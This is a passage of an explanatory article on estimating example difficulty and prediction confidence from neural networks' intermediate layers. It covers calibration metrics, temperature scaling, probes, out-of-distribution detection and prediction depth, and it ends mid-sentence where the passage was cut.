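# Estimating Example Difficulty and Confidence from a Neural Network's Intermediate Layers

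## What are confidence, calibration and intermediate activations?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those produced by the layer before it. A classifier, a network that chooses among a fixed list of answers, also attaches a probability to its choice, which people normally read from the last layer alone. Researchers also use the earlier layers to judge how hard an input is and how likely the answer is to be right, and to detect inputs unlike anything in the training data. This research began with image classifiers and now deals mostly with language models.

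### One image, layer by layer

ResNet-50 is a standard image classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. Each photograph enters as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all. It then passes through sixteen blocks of layers. Each block receives an input x, computes a correction r(x), and outputs x + r(x). The grid shrinks while the number of values at each position grows, from 28 by 28 positions with 512 values each after the fourth block to 14 by 14 with 1,024 after the eighth and 7 by 7 with 2,048 after the fourteenth.

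A layer's activation is the long vector of numbers it outputs for a given photograph, and it changes from one photograph to another. An intermediate layer is any layer between the input and the final layer.

After the last block the network averages each of the 2,048 values over the grid, and the final layer turns the result into 1,000 raw scores, the logits, one for each category. The softmax function then makes probabilities out of the logits z:

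$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With only three categories, softmax converts logits of 4 for "lion", 2 for "leopard" and 1 for "dog" into probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network answers "lion", and its softmax confidence is the probability of that answer, 0.84.

This arithmetic does not guarantee that predictions with a confidence of 0.84 are right 84% of the time. The exponential grows fast, so a small rise in one logit can change the probabilities a lot. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

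### Calibration and how to measure it

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Of a hundred predictions at confidence 0.8, a calibrated network gets eighty right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the ideal as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1,}$$

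where Ŷ is the network's answer, Y the true label and P̂ the stated confidence. No finite test set can check this exactly, since hardly any two predictions share the very same confidence. The usual way round is to sort the predictions into M bins by confidence, often ten or fifteen, and to compare average confidence with accuracy inside each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

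$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Two other common measures need no bins. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) looks only at the probability that the network gave to the true label y of each example:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i(y_i)$$

The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, which counts as 1 for the right class and 0 for every other:

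$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_k \bigl(p_i(k) - \mathbf{1}[k = y_i]\bigr)^2$$

In this form, which *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) uses, the Brier score runs from 0 to 2. *Layer-Stack Temperature Scaling* (Khalifa, Mozer and colleagues, 2022) uses a version that is lower by 1 and can therefore be negative, so the formula is worth checking before comparing Brier scores across papers. Both NLL and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, meaning that predicting the true probabilities gives the best expected score. NLL penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. If the probability given to the true label falls from 0.01 to 0.001, NLL rises from 4.6 to 6.9, while the Brier score hardly changes.

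Suppose a classifier makes twenty predictions. Ten have confidence 0.9, and seven of them are correct. The other ten have confidence 0.6, and six of them are correct. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.2 in the first group and by zero in the second, and each group is half of the total, so the ECE is 0.10. Overall, thirteen of the twenty predictions (65%) are correct. If all twenty had confidence 0.65 instead, the ECE would be zero, even though the confidences would no longer distinguish the more accurate group from the less accurate one.

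The new score is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help someone decide which answers to double-check. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates correct answers from incorrect ones. It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Here the positive cases are the correct answers. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When every prediction has the same score, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

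| Confidence in the two groups | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (original) | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.2450 | 0.719 |
| 0.65 and 0.65 (constant) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.2275 | 0.647 |
| 0.7 and 0.6 (corrected) | 0 | 0.55 | 0.2250 | 0.642 |

The last two columns treat the confidence as a forecast of "correct" or "incorrect", with one squared error per prediction. The bottom row lowers 0.9 to 0.7, the first group's accuracy, and keeps the order of the confidences. That row and the constant one have the same ECE but different Brier scores. A decomposition by the meteorologist Allan Murphy explains the difference. The Brier score equals reliability (the squared calibration error) minus resolution (how far the groups' success rates spread around the average) plus uncertainty (which depends only on overall accuracy). In the example, uncertainty is 0.2275. With the original confidences,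 poor calibration adds 0.02 to the score and resolution subtracts 0.0025. A constant confidence loses that 0.0025 reduction, which is small because the two groups have similar accuracy.

Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026) raise this base-rate objection for language models in *The ACUTE Protocol*. In their example, a model gets half its answers right. An estimator that always gives 0.5 has an ECE of zero, the same as an oracle that gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one. An estimator that gives 0.75 to correct answers and 0.25 to wrong ones separates them perfectly, but its ECE is 0.25, worse than that of random numbers between 0.25 and 0.75. They also object that ECE ignores the stakes, since a stock trade may require 0.9 confidence and a literature summary only 0.5. Their own metric, EURO, sets a confidence threshold according to the stakes, rewards trusting correct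 answers and rejecting wrong ones, and divides the total reward by the oracle's. Averaged over all thresholds, the oracle scores 1 and the constant estimator 0.75.

Khalifa and colleagues point out that ECE is also biased and depends on the number of bins, and *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which binning tended to understate the true error. Calibration still matters, because a doctor who sends only the doubtful scans to a colleague needs predictions made with 0.9 confidence to be right about nine times in ten. But a low ECE should be reported with an AUROC or a proper score.

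### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues made calibration a standard concern in deep learning. Researchers in 2005 had found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class problems. But in 2017, a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.53%, with confidence well above accuracy. A five-layer network designed in 1998 had an ECE of 4.85% on the same data. Deeper and wider networks tended to be worse calibrated, though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown the cause.

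Their remedy was temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a single positive number T before the softmax:

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Temperature scaling uses the T that gives the lowest NLL on held-out data. A T below 1 sharpens the probabilities, while a T above 1 flattens them, bringing them closer to an even split as T grows. In the lion example, T = 2 halves the logits to 2, 1 and 0.5, and confidence falls from 0.84 to 0.63, but the answer is still "lion". Dividing all logits by the same positive number doesn't change their order, and neither does the softmax, so temperature scaling never changes the chosen answer or the accuracy. On the 110-layer ResNet, it cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. A more flexible method that fits a matrix of weights to the logits raised the ECE to 25.49% because it overfitted the small held-out set.

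Temperature scaling never changes how inputs rank by confidence when there are two classes, but it can when there are three or more. An image with logits 2, 0 and 0 has confidence 0.79, and one with logits 1, 0 and −8 has 0.73. At T = 2 these become 0.58 and 0.62, so the second image now ranks higher. In practice such swaps have little effect. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, studied classifiers that decline to answer when confidence is low, and found that rescaling improved calibration but rarely the ranking. Only calibrators that used the network's richer features improved the ranking by much. Ranking is therefore the more interesting problem for methods that use intermediate layers, since adjusting the temperature alone already reduces the ECE so much.

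Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that the newer image models they tested on ImageNet were underconfident, whereas overconfidence had seemed universal in 2017. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with 86.2% accuracy, had an ECE of 0.094, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.016. But on the most heavily corrupted images, temperature scaling raised the ECE of EVA, another recent model, by 0.034. Language models remain poorly calibrated and often overconfident, according to Subramani and colleagues.

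### Reading an intermediate layer

An activation in the middle of a network comes with no label and no probability. To get a prediction out of it researchers use a probe, a small classifier or regressor that they train on a frozen network's activations. The linear probe of Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, takes the activation h at layer k and computes

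$$f_k(h_k) = \text{softmax}(W h_k + b)$$

Training adjusts only W and b to predict the true label. No gradients flow back into the network, so the measurement doesn't change it.

Alain and Bengio put probes along ResNet-50, averaging activations over the grid to keep the probes small, and measured each probe's error on the validation images. The error was 99% on the raw input, compared with 99.9% for random guessing among 1,000 categories. It fell to 94% after the first block, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the sixteenth. It rose only once, by one point at the eighth block. The classes therefore become more linearly separable with depth, meaning that flat boundaries in the space of activations separate them more accurately. Training directly pushes only the last layer to separate the classes, and the steady improvement in earlier layers is a by-product.

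Each layer computes its activation from the previous layer's, so by the data-processing inequality it cannot contain more information about the label than the previous one did. Alain and Bengio explain that depth changes the form of the information without increasing the amount. They illustrate this with a photograph of a lion beside a hexadecimal dump of the same image. The hexadecimal code contains at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the photograph.

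A good probe result shows that information is present in an easily usable form, but not that the network uses it or even that training put it there. In a small digit classifier with random, untrained weights, probes on the features still cut the error from 8% to 2%.

A k-nearest-neighbour probe classifies an image from its activations at one layer, without training any weights. It stores the activations of labelled training images at that layer, finds the k closest to those of the new image, and takes the majority label. Repeating this at every layer shows where the network's final answer first appears and stays. Prediction depth, a measure of how hard an image is, is based on this idea.

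Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next one. In the largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, each token has an activation vector of 1,600 numbers at each of 48 layers, and an output head turns the last layer's vector into logits over 50,257 possible tokens. The logit lens applies that same head to an earlier layer to get a provisional prediction, without any further training. This works because each layer adds a correction to a running vector, as the blocks of a ResNet do, so vectors at different depths share roughly the same coordinates.

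Typically the first layers give nonsense or a word of the right general kind, a plausible guess appears around the middle, and the later layers refine it. Some predictions appear only in the later layers, for instance when the next token is a rare word that the model has to copy from earlier in the text. On one passage, the logit lens showed nothing interpretable in GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, but the tuned lens, a variant that trains a small translation for each layer, could read the earlier layers. A meaningless logit-lens reading is therefore weak evidence that a layer contains nothing useful.

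### Unfamiliar inputs

All of this assumes that the right answer is one of the classifier's classes. A classifier for ten kinds of object that don't include apples will still assign one of the ten to a photograph of an apple, possibly with high confidence. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data.

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), distinguishes two ways in which data can change. In covariate shift, the inputs look different because of noise, a new style or a new camera, but the set of labels stays the same. In semantic shift, the content is new, as when an input belongs to a class absent from the training data, so none of the available labels is correct.

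Benchmarks also grade OOD inputs by how close they are to the training data. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, as near-OOD images. The far-OOD images are digits, textures and scenery, which differ in both meaning and basic appearance and are easier to detect. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found no clean way to separate near from far by meaning for ImageNet, which has 1,000 varied categories. They instead sorted the OOD datasets by how well existing detectors did on them, so "near" in an ImageNet result partly means "hard to detect".

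Researchers disagree about whether a detector should react to covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry image of a dog as in-distribution, because a good classifier should still recognise the dog. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) want detectors tested on such shifts, because a hospital may need to know that a brain scan came from an unfamiliar machine or that smoke has clouded a surgical video. In *OpenMIBOOD*, their set of medical benchmarks, the near-OOD inputs for a classifier of Alzheimer's disease include brain scans with stroke lesions, and the far-OOD inputs are scans of the heart and abdomen. They also class CT scans of the same patients as near-OOD, although the diagnoses are unchanged, because the classifier learned from MRI and its answers would probably be unreliable. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) describes a third option, failure detection, which counts a shifted image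 as in-distribution only if the classifier labels it correctly.

AUROC can also measure OOD detection, where it is the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher "unfamiliar" score than a random normal one. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit experiment, softmax confidence separated real digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90. Confidence on the noise averaged 91%, but confidence on the real digits was usually higher. Confidence can therefore rank inputs well despite being badly calibrated, and even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee that it can rank them at all.

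The other standard figure, FPR95, is the false positive rate at the threshold that gives a 95% true positive rate. Lower is better, but papers differ on which class is positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats in-distribution inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted as in-distribution when the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution images. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution images wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector flags 95% of OOD images. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found papers that cite one another but switch between the two conventions without explanation. Switching the positive class leaves AUROC unchanged, provided the sign of the score is also flipped, but it generally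 changes FPR95, so two papers' FPR95 figures may differ only because they use different conventions.

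## How do an image classifier's layers show that an example is hard?

Before researchers looked at a network's layers, they measured example difficulty (how hard one input is) in two ways. They trained many networks without the example and counted how often those networks classified it correctly, or they recorded how late in training a network learned it.

### Difficulty from retraining and from training time

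Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, call the first measure the consistency score. Take an image x with label y, draw n other images at random as a training set D, train a network f on them and check its answer on x. The expected success rate is

$$C_n(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_{D}\bigl[P(f(x; D) = y)\bigr], \quad (x, y) \notin D$$

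and the consistency score averages it over training sets of different sizes. Doing this separately for each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 would take more than two trillion networks. But one network can score every image outside its own training set, so Jiang and colleagues managed with 2,000 networks for each size, from 10% to 90% of the data.

High-scoring images show typical members of their class, centred and close up. Low-scoring images have wrong labels, show something hard to make out, or show an unusual example of the class, such as a "forest" on fire. For some low-scoring images, the success rate stayed below chance even with 90% of the data. More training data made the ambiguous images more likely to be misclassified, much as children begin to say "goed" once they learn the past-tense rule.

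The second measure needs only one training run. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) counted forgetting events, in which a network starts to misclassify a training image it had classified correctly. Networks forgot some images often and others never, and the pattern was similar across architectures. A related measure, the iteration learned, is the training step from which the network's prediction for an image no longer changes.

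On CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.9 between the consistency score and learning speed, measured as the confidence in the correct label averaged over training. This agreement isn't obvious in advance, since the consistency score is measured on images the network has never seen and learning speed on images it is training on. They probably agree because an image that resembles many others benefits when the network trains on those others. Learning speed is also good for finding bad labels. When Jiang and colleagues gave random labels to a quarter of the CIFAR-10 training set, over 95% of the altered images were among the slowest-learned quarter.

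A finished network's activations are available for any input, including a new photograph. The consistency score and training time are of little use for a new photograph, because the score requires thousands of retrainings and a true label, and training time requires a record of the training run.

### Nearest neighbours at every layer

Two early studies, both from 2018, compared new images with the training images at several layers. In *DNN or k-NN*, Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018) compared a network's predictions with those of simple classifiers, including k-nearest neighbours and logistic regression, applied to its activations. In networks that failed to generalize, memorization appeared only at the last layers. On new data, a network's predictions resembled those of the nearest-neighbour classifier only when the network had not overfitted, so Cohen and colleagues took this similarity as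 a sign of generalization.

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, turned the comparison into a confidence score. Their method finds the 75 training images closest to the new one at every layer and collects their labels. For each possible label j it then counts the neighbours, over all layers λ, that have a different label:

$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\lambda} \#\{\text{neighbours of } x \text{ at layer } \lambda \text{ with a label other than } j\}$$

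A high count α(x, j) means that the training data give label j little support. For comparison, the method computes the same count for several hundred held-out calibration images, using their true labels. The score p_j(x) is the share of calibration images whose count is at least as large as α(x, j). The method predicts the label with the largest p_j, and that value is the prediction's credibility. Papernot and McDaniel define the prediction's confidence as one minus the second-largest p_j.

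Suppose a network has three layers, which together give 225 neighbours, 210 dogs and 15 cats. The number of neighbours with a different label is 15 for "dog" and 210 for "cat". If 600 of 750 calibration images have a count of 15 or more, and 3 have a count of 210 or more, then p is 600/750 = 0.8 for "dog" and 3/750 = 0.004 for "cat". The method predicts "dog" with credibility 0.8 and confidence 1 − 0.004 = 0.996.

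Replacing the final layer's answer with this one hardly changed accuracy, which went from 99.2% to 99.1% on handwritten digits, from 90.6% to 90.9% on house numbers and from 93.4% to 93.6% on traffic signs. The advantage was on unfamiliar inputs. For distorted images and images of classes absent from training, credibility averaged below 10%, while softmax confidence was between 20% and 50%.

On ordinary test images, softmax confidence matched accuracy more closely than credibility did, but nearly all confidence values were above 0.8. Credibility values were more spread out, especially on the house numbers, many of which are hard to classify, and Papernot and McDaniel count this as an advantage. Credibility ranks an image's support against that of the calibration images and doesn't estimate the probability that the classification is correct, so a correctly classified image with average support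 gets a credibility of about 0.5. Getting a calibrated probability would require fitting one to these scores afterwards. Layer-stack temperature scaling, a later method, also uses every layer but is designed to produce calibrated probabilities directly.

### Prediction depth

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors adds up the votes of all layers, which discards their order. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) keeps the order and defines an example's prediction depth as the layer at which the final answer appears and no longer changes.

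1. Set up k-nearest-neighbour probes, with k = 30, at the finished network's input, after particular layers and after the softmax.
2. Run the image of interest through the network and note the label that each probe gives it.
3. Start at the softmax and go back towards the input for as long as the probe's label equals the network's final answer. The last place reached is the prediction depth.

With ŷ for the network's answer and ŷ⁽ʲ⁾ for the label from the probe at layer j, this is

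$$\text{PD}(x) = \min\{\ell : \hat{y}^{(j)}(x) = \hat{y}(x) \text{ for all } j \ge \ell\}$$

Suppose the probes at layers 0 to 5 give cat, dog, cat, dog, dog, dog, and the network outputs "dog". The prediction depth is 3. The "dog" at layer 1 doesn't count, because the probe at layer 2 goes back to "cat". If all six probes gave "dog", the depth would be 0, which means that a probe can already classify the image as a dog from its raw pixels. For a few images, always fewer than one in 10,000, the probe after the softmax gives a different class from the network, so they have no prediction depth.

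The definition uses the network's own answer, so it works for new images without labels. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) instead describes prediction depth as the earliest layer where a probe can classify the image correctly. This version requires the true label and gives a different number whenever the network is wrong.

Baldock and colleagues deliberately chose nearest-neighbour probes over linear ones. When they tried logistic regression, a linear probe, on VGG16, a convolutional network, it separated the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly after the first convolution, so nearly every training image would have looked easy. The nearest-neighbour probes became accurate more gradually, and their accuracy hardly depended on whether they used 3, 10 or 30 neighbours. However, they require storing and searching the whole training set's activations at every probed layer. *Towards Difficulty-Aware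 Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which presents an interactive tool built partly on prediction depth, reduces the storage and computation by compressing the activations and searching for neighbours approximately.

### What depth predicts

Baldock and colleagues trained ResNet18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50), VGG16, and a multilayer perceptron with seven hidden layers and no convolutions. They used four datasets of small images: Fashion MNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each of the twelve combinations of architecture and dataset, they trained 250 networks, holding out a new random tenth of the training data each time for validation, and 25 more networks on all the training data. Prediction depth runs from 0 to 10 in ResNet18 and from 0 to 14 in VGG16.

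Average depth increased from Fashion MNIST to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is the order of difficulty most people would expect. Within a dataset, images with a depth of 0 looked typical, while those whose answer emerged only at the softmax were confusing or mislabeled.

Baldock and colleagues' main result is that the lowest agreement found between retrained networks decreases linearly with an image's average prediction depth. For each image, they took the most common answer among the networks that had not trained on it, the consensus class, and measured agreement as the share of those networks that gave this answer. Nearly all networks agree on images with low depth. At high depth they may disagree widely, though they still agree on some images. This linear relationship has been observed but not proved, and its slope varies with the dataset.

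Some images have a low depth even though the consensus is wrong, because many networks make the same mistake in an early layer and keep it through the later ones. On average, though, answers reached in early layers were right more often than those reached later. Baldock and colleagues also found that an image's depth in a single network predicted agreement among 24 other networks, with agreement falling as depth rose.

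Images whose answer appears in an early layer are also mostly the ones the network learns early in training. The table gives the correlation between depth and learning time for held-out images in VGG16, along with the network's accuracy.

| Dataset | VGG16 accuracy | Correlation of prediction depth with iteration learned |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 93% | 0.79 |
| SVHN | 95% | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83% | 0.70 |
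| CIFAR-100 | 45% | 0.83 |

Baldock and colleagues used modest networks, trained without the usual data augmentation (adding altered copies of the images to the training set). None exceeded 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where Jiang and colleagues reached 95%. Baldock and colleagues expected the same results in larger models and other tasks but left it to others to test this.

### Do the later layers memorize?

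To examine the link between depth and training time, Baldock and colleagues gave random labels to 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained VGG16 on them all. Early in training, the network classified many of the mislabelled images by their original, correct label, and only later learned the random one. The probes showed the same sequence across layers. Many mislabelled images lay among images of their true class in the earlier layers and moved to the class of their random label in the later ones. Baldock and colleagues took this as a common explanation for several known findings, including the claim that early layers generalize while later layers memorize. Cohen and colleagues' result is also consistent with that claim.

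Maini (2023) disputes the claim in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* One experiment replaced the weights of single layers with weights from earlier in training to find which layers a network needs to keep its memorized examples. Most layers were not needed, and those that were needed were generally not the final ones. Often about five neurons or channels, spread over various layers, carried the memorization. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) reports a lack of consensus on which layers memorize and suggests that differing set-ups and definitions of memorization may be the cause.

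Both findings may well be correct, because a nearest-neighbour probe shows the depth at which an image ends up among images with its given label, while replacing weights shows which layers cause it to end up there. A few neurons in a middle layer could start a small shift that later layers amplify, and the probes would detect it only near the end. A high prediction depth is therefore poor evidence that the last layers are mainly responsible for where the image ends up.

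### Margins and the hinge-loss experiment

Prediction depth is also related to how close an image lies to a change of answer. The output margin is the gap between the largest and the second-largest logit. The input margin is the size of the smallest change to the pixels that would alter the answer. Baldock and colleagues estimated it, for an image with predicted class i, as

$$\gamma \approx \min_{j \neq i} \frac{|z_i - z_j|}{\lVert \nabla_x (z_i - z_j) \rVert}$$

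In 25 VGG16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, average prediction depth on the test images had a correlation of −0.70 with the logarithm of the output margin and −0.69 with that of the input margin. Images whose predictions are settled in earlier layers tend to lie further from the decision boundary. The output margin is computed from the final layer's logits, so its correlation with depth means that much of the information in prediction depth is already in the logits. These experiments don't measure how much depth adds once the margin is known.

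Baldock and colleagues then tried to change the margin and see whether depth followed. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding a network for raising its confidence after the answer is right. They replaced it with a zero-margin hinge loss, which for an image with label i is

$$\ell(x) = \sum_{j \neq i} \max(0,\; z_j - z_i)$$

(The paper prints the two logits in reverse order, which would penalize correct answers and contradicts its own description.) This loss drops to zero as soon as the correct logit is the largest, so nothing pushes the margin to grow. Earlier work had linked noisy training to wide margins, so they also replaced ordinary training, which takes large steps on small batches of images, with very small steps computed on all the images at once. Applying or omitting each change gives four combinations.

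| Loss | Training | Accuracy | Average output margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | small batches, large steps | 87.6% | 16 |
| Cross-entropy | all images, small steps | 86.7% | 11 |
| Zero-margin hinge | small batches, large steps | 83.9% | 0.06 |
| Zero-margin hinge | all images, small steps | 69.5% | 0.0002 |

The last combination was the only one in which the classes did not form clusters until the very latest layers, which implies high prediction depths. Baldock and colleagues say this illustrates how strong the link between margin and depth is, and add that many unknown factors may contribute.

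The evidence is weak. To save computation, the researchers used only 4,096 training images from two classes, horses and deer. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so a network at 69.5% has learned rather little, and its probes were only slightly better than those of an untrained network. Late clustering may simply result from poor training. The third row is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a small margin causes late clustering, since its margin is more than 250 times smaller than the first row's and its classes still cluster before the last layers. A small output margin cannot by itself make predictions late, because dividing all the first network's logits by 80,000 would shrink its margin from 16 to 0.0002 without changing any intermediate activation.

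### Four kinds of difficulty

An image's prediction depth can differ depending on whether the network has trained on it. Baldock and colleagues computed both depths for every CIFAR-10 image, averaging one over the networks that had the image in their training split and the other over those that had it in their validation split. The validation depth reflects how hard it is to reach some answer for an unseen image, while the training depth reflects how hard it is to connect the image with others that have the same label. Images at the extremes of both depths fall into four kinds, which the table illustrates with the class "bird" in ResNet18.

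| Depth in validation | Depth in training | Kind | Birds of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Easy | Small garden birds |
| Low | High | Looks like a different class | Birds in flight against a blue sky, which resemble aeroplanes |
| High | Low | Ambiguous unless the label is given | Ostriches |
| High | High | Ambiguous | Unclear photographs and rare types of bird |

For an easy image, all the probes predict the right class, and the share of neighbours that vote for it rises steadily through the layers. A bird that looks like an aeroplane produces the same pattern, but for the wrong class. Wrongly labelled images also belong to this group. These images are the most troublesome for someone deciding whether to trust an answer, because the validation depth is low, retrained networks agree, and the mistake can be found only by checking the true label.

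The two ambiguous kinds do have a high depth in validation, which is a warning sign, and retrained networks agree on them much less. In one kind, such as an image of an ostrich, the early layers place the image among the birds with moderate support, and later layers move it to another class. A fully ambiguous image has little support for any class at first and gets its final class late, though that class is right in a sizeable share of cases. Baldock and colleagues warn that rare but correctly labelled subgroups behave like corrupted images here, so a filter that removes "noisy" examples could remove minorities from the data.

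The ostrich images suggest that a network sometimes reaches the right answer in its middle layers but still gives the wrong output. Baldock and colleagues tested this on the 100 CIFAR-10 images that came closest to the extreme of high validation depth and low training depth. ResNet18 classified 25% of them correctly, while the nearest-neighbour probe at layer 4 got 98% right.

This increase is not available in practice, because the 100 images were selected using their true labels, which new photographs lack. An image has a training depth only if the network has trained on it with its label. When the training depth is low, the early layers already place the image among others with that label. When the validation depth is high, the early and final answers tend to differ. Choosing images with both properties is therefore close to choosing those where an early layer is right and the final one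 is wrong. Using layer 4 for all images would lose accuracy wherever the later layers correct an early mistake. Even a perfect selector would add only 73 correct answers among 50,000 images, raising accuracy by 0.15 percentage points. The experiment does show that a middle layer can contain information about the right class when the final answer is wrong.

A network can also settle on an answer early because it relies on a spurious feature, one that happens to go with a label in the training data without defining it, as grass might go with cows. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) applies prediction depth to such features. It argues that a network relies more on the spurious feature than on the real one when the average depth for the spurious feature is clearly lower, and relies on both about equally when the depths are similar. A drop in depth may therefore mean that the network has found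 a shortcut.

### Does difficulty carry over to people and to other networks?

How hard an image is for a network correlates only loosely with how hard it is for people. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) showed participants 4,771 photographs for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds each and had them choose among 50 kinds of object. They measured an image's difficulty for people as the shortest viewing time at which at least half the participants were right. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, images that people needed longer to recognize had higher prediction depths, were learned later in training and were misclassified after smaller perturbations. But the three scores together predicted whether an image needed a short, medium or long viewing time with only 47.7% accuracy. ObjectNet, a dataset of household photographs, was about as hard as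 ImageNet for people but much harder according to scores computed from networks.

Networks agree with one another more than with people about which examples are hard. Baldock and colleagues found that prediction depth was highly consistent between random seeds, which set a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. Their two convolutional networks agreed more closely with each other than VGG16 did with the perceptron. Jiang and colleagues compared consistency scores from four convolutional networks and found rank correlations above 0.91. *Let's Agree to Agree* (Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall, 2019) found that networks learn the examples of common benchmarks in a similar order, especially when they share an architecture. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024) found that the scores most stable between runs were also stable between LeNet, a very small network, and ResNet-18.

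High correlations over a whole dataset can hide much disagreement about single images. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding (2021) found that 46.0% of the ImageNet validation images were "trivial", meaning every model in the comparison got them right, and 11.5% were "impossible", meaning every model got them wrong. Clear differences between models appeared only after both groups were removed. Part of the agreement on difficulty probably comes from these images.

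Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) ran the most thorough test of stability in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 forty times and computed a range of difficulty scores for the training images. The scores varied from run to run, especially for hard images. Even when scores were averaged over five runs, the typical image's rank differed by 1,500 to 5,000 places (3% to 10% of the dataset) between one set of five runs and another. When the images were split into an easier and a harder half, 5% to 20% of them changed halves between the two sets.

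Kwok and colleagues included the iteration learned, which correlates with prediction depth, though they did not include prediction depth itself. Their results suggest caution about the depth of one image in one network. The finding that depth in a single network predicts agreement among others is an average over thousands of images, so it can hold even if the depths of individual images are unreliable.

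Kwok and colleagues also found that, averaged over many runs, nearly all their scores had rank correlations above 0.6 with one another, even when the formulas were very different. A single underlying dimension accounted for about 85% of the variation. The correlations of 0.70 to 0.83 between prediction depth and iteration learned are therefore less striking than they look, although the study that reported them used a different correlation measure and different images. Kwok and colleagues looked only at training images, and they suspect that difficulty in validation forms a second shared dimension, which would be consistent with the two axes behind the four kinds.

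Some researchers combine several scores. *Anatomy of a failure* averages prediction depth with learning speed, forgetting and other measures, because a single score may confuse difficulty with membership of a particular subgroup. Combining scores may reduce bias but is unlikely to reduce noise. When Kwok and colleagues merged their scores into one, rankings varied between runs about as much as before, although averaging over more runs did reduce the variation.

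A network's architecture affects the difficulty scores of some images much more than others. For most kinds of score, Kwok and colleagues could perfectly distinguish ResNet from VGG networks using the scores of eight well-chosen images. Most images had scores that depended on the model.

The evidence for images comes mostly from convolutional networks. Jiang and colleagues left vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, to future work, and none of the three architectures Baldock and colleagues used is a vision transformer. Researchers have since applied similar measures, such as settling depth in language models, to other kinds of data. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) studies large pretrained models for tables of data and records the class predicted at each of 24 layers. There too, many predictions become final at a shallow layer while others keep changing until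 late, and this varies widely between datasets.

That study also separates predictions by the path they take. Some reach the final class early and stay, some leave it briefly and return, some reach it only in a late layer, and some switch several times. Prediction depth can be the same for several of these paths. If ten probes in a row classify an image as "dog", the next as "cat", and the last as "dog" again, the image gets the same depth as one that only the last probe classifies as "dog".

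## Why would earlier layers add anything to the final softmax?

Prediction depth and similar measures use the same activations that produce the softmax, but the softmax can contain less information than the earlier layers do.

Let C be 1 if the network's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, x the input, h_k the activation at layer k and s the softmax output. The mutual information I(C; A) measures how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about C. As with information about the label, the data-processing inequality lets each layer lose information about correctness but not add any:

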